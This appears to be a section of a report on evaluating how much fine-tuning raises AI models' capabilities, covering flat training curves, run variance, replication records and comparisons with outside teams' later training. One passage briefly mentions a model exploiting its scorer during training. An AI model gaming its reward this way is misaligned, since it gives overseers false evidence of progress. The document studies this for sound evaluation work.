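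The tester checks the training groups first because their data is already in the logs. If only 6 of the 64 groups in each update contain both successes and failures, the model has learned from about 1,200 groups instead of 12,800. The tester should then switch to easier tasks, use larger groups or warm the model up on demonstrations, and repeat the small trial. The tester should also check for missing rewards, which some software silently records as zeros. If many are missing, the tester has to fix the scorer and start again.

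If most groups are mixed, the tester should check the update next. This involves comparing the two programs' probabilities for the same tokens, confirming that tool output stays out of the update, and repeating the test of memorising ten tasks. If any of these checks fails, the 200 updates are no evidence about the model. The tester should fix the fault and restart from the original weights, since the faulty updates may have damaged the current ones.

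The third check is to compare the training reward with the validation score. If the reward has risen from 20 to 45 per cent while validation has stayed flat, the model is learning something that doesn't carry over to the validation tasks, and continuing the run unchanged would be a waste. Reading the highest-scoring attempts should show whether the model is exploiting the scorer or has learned patterns specific to a few projects. In the first case, the tester can repair the scorer and go back to a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared. In the second, the tester can add tasks from other projects.

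The control model comes last because it needs its own run, unless the tester trained it in advance. If the control should gain 15 points but gains nothing, the tester should tune the recipe on it before doing more work on the candidate. If the control improves as expected, the candidate itself becomes a more likely cause of the flat curve.

A run that passes all four checks should still continue to 400 updates, because it has gone only a little beyond the early stretch that Khatri and colleagues left out of their forecasts. If the score starts to rise, the tester should use the full budget. If it is still flat at that point, the tester can reasonably end the run, record that this recipe produced no measurable gain in 400 updates, and use the remaining GPU-hours for longer tasks or a different scaffold.

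## Reporting the run so that others can repeat it

A training run gives the evaluator a score for one trained model. Before relying on that score, people need to know how much it would change if someone repeated the work. The same team could repeat its run unchanged, another team could try to reproduce the result from the written report, or a team could design its own recipe and see whether it reaches the same conclusion about the candidate model.

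A result can pass only some of these checks. If a bug in the training software keeps the curve flat, the team will get a flat curve every time it repeats the run, and so will anyone who copies its code. A team with a different recipe has a better chance of finding the ability that the bug hid.

### Why the same run gives different results

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In reinforcement learning, it usually determines the order of the tasks, the words the model picks and the starting values of an adapter. A team that reuses the seed rarely gets the same run again, although in principle it should.

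Rounding is one reason a repeated run can differ from the original. A machine that keeps three digits would calculate 1.00 + 0.004 as 1.00, and adding another 0.004 would leave it at 1.00. If it added the two small numbers first, the total would be 1.01. GPU software changes the order of its sums depending on how many requests it is handling at once. The differences are tiny, but they can decide a near tie between two tokens, after which the agent runs a different command and gets a different reply.

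According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines wrote software that fixes the order and got identical output from 1,000 runs of a small Qwen model, but this reduced the speed by about 61.5 per cent. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a method that also works when the number of GPUs changes. The number format matters too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), changing the batch size typically changed token probabilities six or seven times as much in the BF16 format as in the more finely rounded FP16. Exact repetition is useful for finding bugs, but it doesn't show how typical a run was, because an unlucky run will give the same result each time it is repeated.

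Timing also makes runs vary when generation and updates happen at the same time. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which trains models to work in a terminal, used attempts generated by weights up to 16 updates old. If a test server is slow, different attempts go into each update, even with the same seed.

Tools and websites also change. The gpt-oss team let its model browse the web during training, and anyone repeating the run now would find different pages. Local services can affect results too. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) tested agents on imitation websites. With identical set-ups, they got five successes out of five, then none out of five. Their server had been reloading the model before every attempt.

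Repeated runs will reveal the noise from a scorer that crashes at random, but a fixed mistake in the scorer is harder to notice because the results are consistent and look reliable. Benchmarks also change when people correct such mistakes. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* cites shifts of up to 12 points in the scores of leading agents.

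### How much training runs vary

Several teams published repeated reinforcement learning runs in 2026. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained agents for machine learning work, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, and *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to reason about images. The three runs in OpenThoughts-Agent were nearly identical, with small differences such as the learning rate. Sahu and Pandey combined GRPO with imitation of a stronger model to teach an agent to click a filter on a mock job site. The standard deviation in the table is roughly how far a typical run is from the average.

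| Study | Parameters | Runs | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, baseline method | 9 billion | 3 | 84.2 to 84.8%, standard deviation 0.3 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | 3 per setting | Standard deviation about 0.5 points or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | 3 per setting | Standard deviation about 0.7 to 1.0 points |
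| *MLToolBench*, rewarding only the outcome | 35 billion | 3 | 46.8 to 48.8%, standard deviation 1.0 point |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | 8 billion | 3 | Averages within about 2 points of each other |
| Sahu and Pandey, clicking the filter | 35 billion | 5 | 0 to 86%, standard deviation 35 points |

In an early draft, Sahu and Pandey concluded that training could not teach the agent to click the filter, because the agent scored 0 out of 14. Five runs with different seeds then scored 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 per cent, compared with 5 per cent before training. In a larger experiment, the seed explained at most a tenth of the variation. On the filter task, the batch of training examples the researchers happened to collect explained almost half. Repeating a run with only the seed changed can therefore make a training recipe look more consistent than it is.

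Most of the small spreads in the table come from averages over many tasks. A safety test often looks for a narrow skill that the model almost never shows at first, which is more like learning to click the filter. Sahu and Pandey estimate that a single run on the filter task had about a 30 per cent chance of failing almost completely. At that rate, three independent runs would all fail only 2.7 per cent of the time, so two extra runs greatly reduce the risk of wrongly concluding that the model cannot learn the skill.

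Results also vary between runs in other kinds of further training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models on written examples of reasoning in Greek. They spent weeks building five more datasets to improve the score before they tried changing only the seed. Three runs then scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent, a wider range than any difference between datasets that they had been trying to explain.

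*What Broke & Why* gives the standard formula for how many runs each recipe needs in a comparison:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference the tester wants to detect. The constants set the usual 95 per cent confidence level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If σ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs of each recipe, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 100. Each run in the software repair example costs $17,000, so few evaluators could afford either.

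A safety tester seldom needs to rank two recipes so precisely. It matters more whether any run comes close to a dangerous level, because an outsider can train several times and keep the best model. The tester should therefore report every run separately, because an average of 53 per cent would hide that three of Sahu and Pandey's five runs exceeded 75 per cent. Three similar scores are weak evidence that a recipe gives consistent results. On two simulated control tasks in *CRAX* (2026), three runs happened to give very similar results, but the next 17 did not match them.

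### Sampling error in the final test

The same trained model gets different scores when it repeats a test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature on SWE-bench Verified, ten times each. The best and worst scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Some runs used a temperature of zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token, but their scores varied about as much. Temperature zero also cut one model's score from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent, so a tester who uses it to make the test repeatable may underestimate the model's ability by about a third.

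Suppose the repair agent tries 100 held-out bugs once each and fixes half of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a score and the true success rate, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

If another model tries 100 different bugs and scores about the same, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points. At the usual 95 per cent level, the tester can tell the models apart only if their scores differ by at least 1.96 × 7.1 ≈ 14 points. With 500 bugs each, a difference of about 6 points would be enough.

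Giving both models the same bugs helps because neither model can get an easier set. Suppose each model has a 90 per cent chance of fixing any bug in one half of the set and a 10 per cent chance in the other half. The average is still 50 per cent, but chance variation between attempts adds a standard error of only √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points, to each score. A difference of about 8 points is then enough to tell the models apart. With ten attempts per bug, the standard error falls below 1 point and a difference of about 3 points is enough. This precision applies only to these 100 bugs, because we would learn little from more attempts at them about how the models would do on others.

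The tester can also count the bugs whose result changed. On 100 shared repair tasks, *OpenThoughts-Agent* reports that reinforcement learning turned 18 failures into successes and one success into a failure. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 13,000 comparisons. Counting the losses as well as the gains is important because results can change even without training. In *ReFold* (2026), an unchanged agent tried the same 50 tasks twice, and the second time it solved five that it had failed and failed three that it had solved.

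None of this shows what another training run would have produced. Suppose runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 4 points, and testing the model once on the 100 bugs adds 3 points. The combined error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. Making ten attempts per bug reduces it only to about 4.1 points, while training two models, testing each once and averaging the results reduces it to √(5² / 2) ≈ 3.5 points. More testing is much cheaper than more training, but it cannot reduce the error for a single model below 4 points.

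Wallace and colleagues label the intervals in their chart of gpt-oss cyber results as 95 per cent confidence intervals, but the method described in a footnote produces 90 per cent intervals. They resampled the attempts at each question, recalculated the share of questions solved within 12 attempts, and took the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves 5 per cent outside at each end. A 95 per cent interval would run from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th and would usually be about a fifth wider.

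Either the label or the footnote is wrong, but the main cyber finding holds either way. The gain from training was already within the original model's error bars, so it would also be within wider ones. Wider error bars would make the gap between gpt-oss and o3 slightly less certain. A larger limitation is that the intervals leave out the variation that would come from choosing different questions or repeating the training. For some of its results, *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) resampled the tasks instead. It acknowledged that this missed the variation between repeated attempts, which it then measured separately.

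### What to record

To repeat the run, another team needs much more than a list of training settings. The team running the test should save the necessary details as it works, because some will be hard to reconstruct later.

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The exact starting weights, every checkpoint measured and the rule for choosing among them |
| Data | Every training and test task, the order of use, and any tasks removed, with the reason |
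| Environments | Versions of the containers, tools and benchmarks, the limits on time and memory, and saved copies of web responses |
| Reward code | The scorer itself, including what it does after a crash or a timeout |
| Hyperparameters | Learning rate, group size, attempt length, number format, GPU type and the maximum age of an attempt |
| Test settings | Scaffold, instructions, temperature, number of attempts and how the program extracts the answer |
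| Seeds | Every seed and which parts of the program it controls |
| Runs | Every run, including those that crashed, showed no gain or ended early |
| Cost | GPU-hours for all the runs together, and staff time by type of expertise |
| Stopping rule | The rule as written before the run, and any departures from it |

*OpenThoughts-Agent* is a good example of much of this. It identifies the exact version of each of its three code repositories and explains that a timeout earned zero reward and that the program ignored attempts that failed because of network trouble. It also reports that the average reward in its main run peaked at about 0.51 and later collapsed to below 0.15, and that the released checkpoint comes from before the collapse. Without that information, a second team might train for longer, get a much worse model and conclude that the recipe doesn't work.

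The same project tried to confirm a score of 62.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for a published model trained on OpenSWE tasks. It had the weights and some settings that the model's developers sent privately, but not their full testing software. It measured 44.0 per cent on a subset of 100 of the 500 tasks. The choice of subset is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap, and the project could not find the cause. Outsiders trying to repeat a pre-release safety test usually won't have the trained weights either.

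Test settings can reverse a conclusion. *What Broke & Why* describes a trained model that scored 16.7 points higher than the original model under one way of generating answers, but 23.6 points lower when both models could reason before answering.

A report also needs to explain what its seeds control. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) examines a robot-learning system whose reported seeds were never passed to the simulated environment, so object positions varied even when the seed was the same. The released code also crashed with the software versions it specified.

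A complete list of runs matters in safety work because a developer hoping to release a model is tempted to publish the weakest run, which makes the model look safest, whereas researchers who want to impress readers are tempted to publish their best. GPU-hours and staff time let readers compare the developer's effort with that of the outsider the test was supposed to imitate.

### Publishing the result without the dangerous parts

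A record that lets another evaluator repeat the training could also help someone misuse the model. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their method, judging that it would give attackers little help. That was a reasonable choice, but it means readers cannot repeat the work.

The developer can usually publish the stopping rule, the number of failed runs, the hours of staff time and how the team calculated its intervals, because these would help an attacker very little. Training tasks and scorers for a dangerous skill are more sensitive because they could save an attacker months of work.

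One compromise is to publish a harmless parallel task in full. The tester uses the same software and a similar budget to train a second copy of the model on public software repairs, then releases the tasks, code, settings and curves. Other teams can repeat this run and judge whether the tester knows how to train the model. They still can't check the tasks or the scorer in the dangerous area. A recipe for general agents isn't entirely harmless, since Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at hacking without the cyber data. But several detailed recipes are already public, and another for repairing software would probably add little risk.

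A second evaluator could also replicate the sensitive work confidentially. How much it can confirm depends on how much of the work it repeats. The figures below use the software repair example, where the new measurement consists of eight attempts at each of 500 tasks.

| Work by the second evaluator | What it can confirm | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the record and a sample of attempts | The method is sensible | Almost none |
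| Tests the trained checkpoint again | The score is correct for that checkpoint | About 45 |
| Repeats the training from the record | The record is complete and the result was not a fluke | About 5,800 |
| Develops its own recipe | The conclusion does not depend on one team's method | About 29,000 to 58,000 |

METR's review of the gpt-oss method was close to the first row, since METR did not repeat the training. SecureBio's tests of the trained gpt-oss were closer to the second, although they used different questions from OpenAI's. Testing the checkpoint again takes so little work that a developer would need a good reason to refuse it.

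If the second evaluator repeats the training, both sides should agree beforehand how close the scores have to be. With a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, two correctly performed runs will differ by more than 11 points about one time in 20, so a large difference should be investigated before anyone treats it as a failed replication. The second evaluator also has to protect the tasks and the trained weights as carefully as the first. In return, its contract should let it publish, without the developer's approval, whether the result held and what was missing from the record.

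Registering thresholds in advance guards against people changing them after seeing the score. OpenAI says it set thresholds for biology beforehand but has not published them. A developer can commit to a threshold without revealing it by publishing a hash of the file that contains it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one digit in the file would change the hash.

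The developer has to share the hash with someone outside its team before training starts. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) lists a hash and a time for each of its registered plans, but acknowledges that readers can check only that the files match, not when they were written. Posting the hash publicly or sending it to the second evaluator would give it a date that others can confirm.

The file should also specify the tasks, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. In one comparison in *What Broke & Why*, the best method depended on the measure, so if a threshold doesn't specify its measure, the developer could choose a favorable one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos registered their targets before a later reinforcement learning run, so they had to report a 9.1-point gain in the model's ability to reason in English when asked as a real improvement that missed its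 target.

The developer should also give a date for opening the file. If the exact threshold would help an attacker, an outside reviewer can read the threshold and publish only whether the model crossed it.

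## Comparing evaluators' results with what outsiders achieve after release

A second evaluator can show that a test result is repeatable, but it becomes clearer whether the result came close to the model's limit only after outsiders have trained the released weights. Several teams have done this for programming and reasoning, and evaluators can compare their own results with the teams' published scores.

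### Four projects that trained released models

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an early example. The cloud company and a research team called Agentica used only reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 4,500 software repair tasks from R2E-Gym, in R2E-Gym's scaffold. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23 to 42.2 per cent over 200 updates. The run would cost about $27,000 at November 2026's H100 price, which many university groups could afford.

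Prime Intellect had a much larger budget. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, Z.AI's 106-billion-parameter base model. They first trained it to imitate millions of worked answers, many from a DeepSeek model, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science, logic, web research and software repair. Renting their cluster for the full two months would cost about $5 million at November's H200 price.

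Z.AI had trained the same base model into its own product, GLM-4.5-Air, so INTELLECT-3 can be compared with it directly. INTELLECT-3 scored higher on all six benchmarks in its results table, by 1.1 to 8 points. But those benchmarks test reasoning, knowledge and short programs, so the higher scores are weak evidence that it became a better agent than GLM-4.5-Air.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on a large body of code, then reinforcement learning in the scaffold that Cursor's customers use. The model's score rose from 47.3 to 61.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench and from 36.0 to 61.3 per cent on CursorBench, a private set of tasks from Cursor's engineers. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used a hosted training service under an authorised commercial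 partnership.

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a finished model that already solved around 60 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and so had less obvious room to improve than the models in the other three projects. They trained it separately in three scaffolds, each time on the same 2,699 tasks, and gained 5.8 to 9.4 points. They report the highest score that any checkpoint reached on the test itself, which probably overstates the gains slightly.

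The download page for one of these models, Lego-X's *qwen3_5_35b_a3b_cc_200k_rl*, lists 24 GPUs and 126 updates. If each update took about an hour, as in one of the team's timing tests, the run took roughly 3,000 GPU-hours.

| Project | Starting model | Time since its release | Compute | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (July 2025) | Qwen3-32B | 2 months | 64 H100s for six days, about 9,200 GPU-hours | 8 main contributors |
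| INTELLECT-3 (December 2025) | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | 4 months | 512 H200s over two months, up to 740,000 GPU-hours | 22 people |
| Composer 2 (March 2026) | Kimi K2.5 | 2 months | GPU clusters in three regions | Cursor's research team |
| LEGO-RL (August 2026) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | At most 8 months | 24 GPUs per run | 12 people at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong |

None of these teams started from gpt-oss, so their results can't show directly whether OpenAI came close to that model's limit.

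### Separating training from repeated attempts and scaffolds

The 59 per cent score that Together AI advertised for DeepSWE comes from making 16 attempts at each task. One model judged the finished repairs, another wrote extra tests, and the software submitted the attempt that looked best. Training accounts for about 19 points of the 36-point rise from the original model's 23 per cent, and choosing among attempts accounts for about 17. The original model would presumably have gained from 16 attempts too, so a fair comparison would give both models the same number of attempts.

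DeepSWE solved 71 per cent of the tasks in at least one of its 16 attempts. An outsider who can easily recognise success, for example because a program either runs or crashes, could get close to this higher figure.

Repeated attempts also help show what kind of improvement training produced. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If so, training would raise the average score but not the best score from several attempts. Cursor found that both rose throughout Composer 2's training, which suggests that the model learned to solve new tasks. An evaluator could not have found that ability just by giving the original model the same number of attempts.

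Scaffolds can account for as much of a gain as training does. These are the scores from Du and colleagues:

| Scaffold | Before training | After training in that scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands SDK | 64.0% | 70.4% | 6.4 points |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 5.8 points |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 9.4 points |

Someone who tested the original model in OpenCode and the trained one in OpenHands would report a gain of 13.2 points. More than half of it, 6.8 points, would come from changing the scaffold.

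The imbalance was much larger for a weaker model. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four scaffolds. Reinforcement learning added an estimated 0.5 to 0.8 points on average in those scaffolds, while the average score in the best scaffold was 7.1 points higher than in the worst. The researchers found no significant gain in a fifth scaffold that they had kept out of training. They trained on only 183 tasks and mostly reused a fixed set of attempts, so a fuller run might have done better.

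A gain can also disappear when someone else measures it in a different scaffold. KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev is another team's trained version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Du and colleagues found that it scored 3.4 points higher than its starting model in Claude Code, the scaffold its developers had used for their reported results, but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands.

The choice of baseline also matters for Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7 per cent and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 per cent, both in Cursor's scaffold. Moonshot had reported 73.0 per cent for Kimi K2.5 in its own tests. The gain is therefore 8.6 points over Cursor's baseline or 0.7 over Moonshot's. The larger figure better estimates the effect of training within Cursor's scaffold, but the smaller one may matter more to a safety tester because it is closer to what the release made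 possible beyond careful use of the original model.

### Whether a heavily trained model has little left to gain

Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted improvements from training gpt-oss further, and their small gain in cybersecurity fits that expectation. The LEGO-RL and Composer 2 results are harder to reconcile with a general rule that heavily trained models have little left to gain, because both teams started from models that were already competent agents.

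Gains in points can make these models look closer to their limits than they are, because a model that starts at 64 per cent has fewer tasks left to learn. The last column therefore divides each gain by the share of tasks the original model failed.

| Project and test | Before | After, one attempt per task | Gain | Share of the original failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% | 42.2% | 19.2 points | 25% |
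| LEGO-RL, SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands | 64.0% | 70.4% | 6.4 points | 18% |
| Composer 2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | 8.6 points | 25% |
| Composer 2, Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% | 14.4 points | 27% |
| Composer 2, CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | 25.3 points | 40% |

By this measure, Composer 2's 8.6-point gain is about as large as DeepSWE's 19.2-point gain. The measure is crude because the remaining tasks are usually harder, and some may have faulty tests that no model can pass.

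Du and colleagues also show how easily a tester could wrongly conclude that a model has nothing left to learn. They trained copies of the same model on four sets of 951 tasks. With tasks chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard, the average score after the early part of training was 67.1 per cent. With a random sample, the score ended where it had started. The model used for screening never solved 73 per cent of the tasks in the collection that sample came from, and always solved another 13 per cent.

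The flat gpt-oss result could be explained by few of OpenAI's 264 challenges having suited the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, improved a great deal after training on a broad mix of tasks.

But all the outside projects here worked on software or reasoning, where teams can collect thousands of automatically scored tasks. Outsiders might struggle as OpenAI did in a field where good tasks are scarce. Even there, a flat curve is good evidence about the set of tasks used, but much weaker evidence of what a team with better tasks could do.

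### Why the developer might do better

A developer's own evaluators have the original software, data and staff, while outsiders have to rediscover much of what the developer knows. For example, Senghaas and colleagues cite evidence that a model first trained with an optimiser called Muon does best if later training uses Muon too. An outsider who doesn't know which optimiser the developer used may have to find out by trial and error.

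DeepSWE describes several approaches that worked poorly for an outside team. Together AI reports four attempts that began by training Qwen3-32B to imitate Claude models and then applied reinforcement learning, but none improved after 100 updates. Two other task collections gave limited gains, often because the model failed every attempt at a task. A developer with experience of the model might have avoided some of these problems.

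Alibaba's own products roughly show the size of this advantage. In the summer of 2025 it released Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a general model, and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a programming specialist of the same size. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports SWE-bench Verified scores of 22.0 per cent for the general model and 51.6 per cent for the specialist. *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* reports that Nebius, an outside cloud company, later trained the general model on successful attempts by a much larger Alibaba model and reached 50.3 per cent, matching its own measurement of the specialist.

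About seven months after the general model's release, the project described in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* raised the same model's score to 64.0 per cent, 12.4 points above Alibaba's specialist. But Alibaba was building a product and had no reason to put all its effort into one benchmark. A developer running a worst-case test might have scored higher.

### Why outsiders might do better

Time helps outsiders in several ways, and the history of Qwen3-32B shows some of them. Alibaba published the model in April 2025, and DeepSWE reached 42.2 per cent that July. By early 2026, *SWE-Lego* had reached 52.6 per cent with 18,000 recorded attempts and no reinforcement learning. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, a collection of 258,000 recorded attempts at 51,000 tasks, took the same starting model to a single-attempt score of 59.4 per cent, slightly higher than DeepSWE had reached with 16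 attempts.

| Project | Starting model | One attempt | Choosing among several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | 42.2% | 59.0% |
| *SWE-Lego* | Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 58.8% |
| *CoderForge-Preview* | Qwen3-32B | 59.4% | |
| Nebius | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 50.3% | |
| *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 64.0% | |

The teams used different scaffolds, so part of the difference may not come from training. SWE-bench Verified is also an old public test, and Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that frontier models could reproduce some official repairs from memory. Even so, the 17-point increase over DeepSWE is more than twice the scaffold effect that Du and colleagues measured on a similar model.

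Better models to copy from probably account for some of the later gains. The Alibaba model that Nebius used for its recorded attempts came out after Qwen3-32B, so an evaluator testing Qwen3-32B before its release could not have used it. More recent projects also combine methods. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The trained model scored 63.5 per cent with one attempt, and 71.2 per cent when the software generated more possibilities and selected among them.

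Cursor's second agent built on the Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, released in May 2026, shows how much one team can add by returning to the same weights. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In some of them, an agent removed a feature from a working program and the model had to rebuild it.

Cursor also added a newer training method that gives feedback on individual mistakes. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and records how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the reminder. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the whole attempt one score, which a single bad call among hundreds would barely affect.

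The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that the new agent scored 79.8 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual, 6.1 points above Composer 2. That is also 6.8 points above Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5, so the gain no longer depends on the choice of baseline. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* provides some outside confirmation, reporting that Composer 2.5 came third on a coding index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

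Cursor probably used far more compute than the outsiders considered in most safety tests could. It says that 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute budget went on further training and reinforcement learning. If the remaining 15 per cent was Moonshot's original training, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot. Few attackers could train a model on that scale, but they could use one if a company like Cursor published the weights.

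### The best of many teams

An evaluator usually produces one result, but anyone can download the best of many public versions of the model. Suppose 100 comparable teams train the same model and their final scores average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest score will probably be well above 50 even if the teams are equally skilled.

If F(x) is the chance that one team scores below x, the chance that all n teams score below x is

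F(x)^n

If the teams' results are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 4 points, that is 2.51 × 4 ≈ 10 points above the mean.

| Number of teams | Expected best score, in points above the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.0 |

An evaluator of average skill who trains the model once would therefore expect to score 50 per cent, while the best outsider reaches about 60. If the evaluator made three independent attempts with different recipes, the expected gap would shrink to 6.6 points. Going from 100 outside teams to 1,000 raises the best outsider's expected score by only 3 points, so the evaluator needs only a rough estimate of the number of teams.

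Real teams break all of these assumptions. Their results are not independent, because they share software, tasks and published recipes. CoderForge-Preview, for example, draws on three task collections that other projects also use. If the correlation between teams is ρ, the expected lead of the best team is

2.51 × 4 × √(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the lead from 10 points to about 7. But sharing also lets one good idea raise every team's score, and lets a team start from the best model published by others. Improvements can then build on one another, so the final result may be higher than any of 100 isolated teams would have achieved.

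The teams are not comparable either. Prime Intellect had access to up to 80 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSWE used. The best result may come from the richest or most skilled team, in which case the number of ordinary teams hardly matters. The scores may also be far from normally distributed, because many runs fail, a few lead to important discoveries, and no score can exceed 100 per cent.

Some of the winner's lead will be luck in the final test. If testing error has a standard deviation of 2 points, real differences between teams have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points rather than the observed 4, because the variances of independent effects add. The top team would then be about 7.5 points better than average, and the other 2.5 points of its lead would be luck. A tester should measure the best public models again on new tasks before using their scores.

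The calculation is a useful warning about single results, but adding 10 points to every evaluation would be a mistake. The right adjustment depends on how much teams vary and how their methods improve, and the calculation can't determine either. Published scores are a poor source for both because teams whose training fails often publish nothing.

### Reading the July 2026 comparison of open and closed models

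Comparisons between open-weight and closed models usually leave out the work outsiders do after release. One example is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated operations, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

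AISI says it did no special elicitation, so its results "likely slightly underestimate" what open-weight models can do. It found that a larger token budget didn't change which closed models were comparable on the short tasks, which is some evidence against a large effect from running the models for longer. The result provides little evidence about the effect of training, which raised software scores by more than 5 points in most of the projects above.

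On the long operations, AISI could not tell whether models stopped because they lacked security knowledge or because they were poor at carrying out long plans. If the problem was carrying out plans, general agent training might help. Outsiders could also make repeated attempts cheaply, since one long run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models that AISI priced.

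The 4 to 7 months are therefore best read as the gap between models as released. Whether outside training shortens that gap depends on how long the training takes. Suppose closed models improve by 2 points a month, and a new open-weight model scores 60, which closed models reached five months before its release. Closed models would then have reached 66 two months before the release. If outsiders raise the open-weight model's score to 66 in one month, the gap falls to three months, but if they take three months, it is still five.

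Defenders who plan around the estimate should allow for a shorter gap, especially after the release of a model that many teams already know how to train. They can't work out how much shorter from AISI's figures.

### An experiment that would measure the difference

Evaluators could measure how much their tests miss by running them on an older model whose later history is public. Qwen3-32B would be a good choice. Several independent teams would train it using only the papers, software, tasks and stronger models available when Alibaba released it in April 2025. Each team would have a fixed number of GPU-hours and 30 days, to match the short access evaluators usually get.

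Hindsight would be the main difficulty. Anyone who has followed the field knows that R2E-Gym worked well for this model and that some other collections didn't. The organisers could recruit engineers who haven't trained coding agents before and give them a library of material from the period. The teams would have to use that library to justify their choices before training. They would also need AI assistants from the same period, since a current one could suggest methods that nobody knew in 2025.

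The organisers would then collect the best public versions of Qwen3-32B from October 2025 and April 2026, six and twelve months after the release. They should test the top three from each date, because the highest published score may be due to luck. All the models would get the same number of attempts at the same new, private repair tasks, in at least two scaffolds.

The main result would be the share of the later gain that evaluators had found:

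(evaluators' score − original score) / (best later score − original score)

A share of 1 would mean that the evaluators had matched the best outsiders, and a share of 0.5 would mean that they had found half of the eventual improvement. The organisers should publish each team's share separately, since an average of 0.5 is much less useful if teams range from 0.1 to 0.9.

If five teams each used five to ten times as much compute as DeepSWE, they would need about 230,000 to 460,000 H100-hours in total. That would cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million at November's prices, plus wages. The share is probably different for a heavily trained agent, so the organisers should repeat the experiment on at least one such model, perhaps Kimi K2.5 once a full year of later versions exists.

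None of the evaluations and training projects described so far followed this design. The published results on Qwen3-32B allow only a crude substitute, with DeepSWE standing in for the evaluators and CoderForge-Preview for the best later outsider:

(42.2 − 23.0) / (59.4 − 23.0) ≈ 0.53

On these figures, a capable team working two months after the release achieved about half the improvement that another team had by early 2026. DeepSWE was not a safety test, the scaffolds may differ, and other versions of Qwen3-32B may have scored higher than CoderForge-Preview's.

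In 2025, OpenAI ran held-out tests on a version of gpt-oss that it had trained for the evaluation. The weights have now been public for 16 months, so OpenAI could run the same tests on the strongest public versions and publish the comparison.
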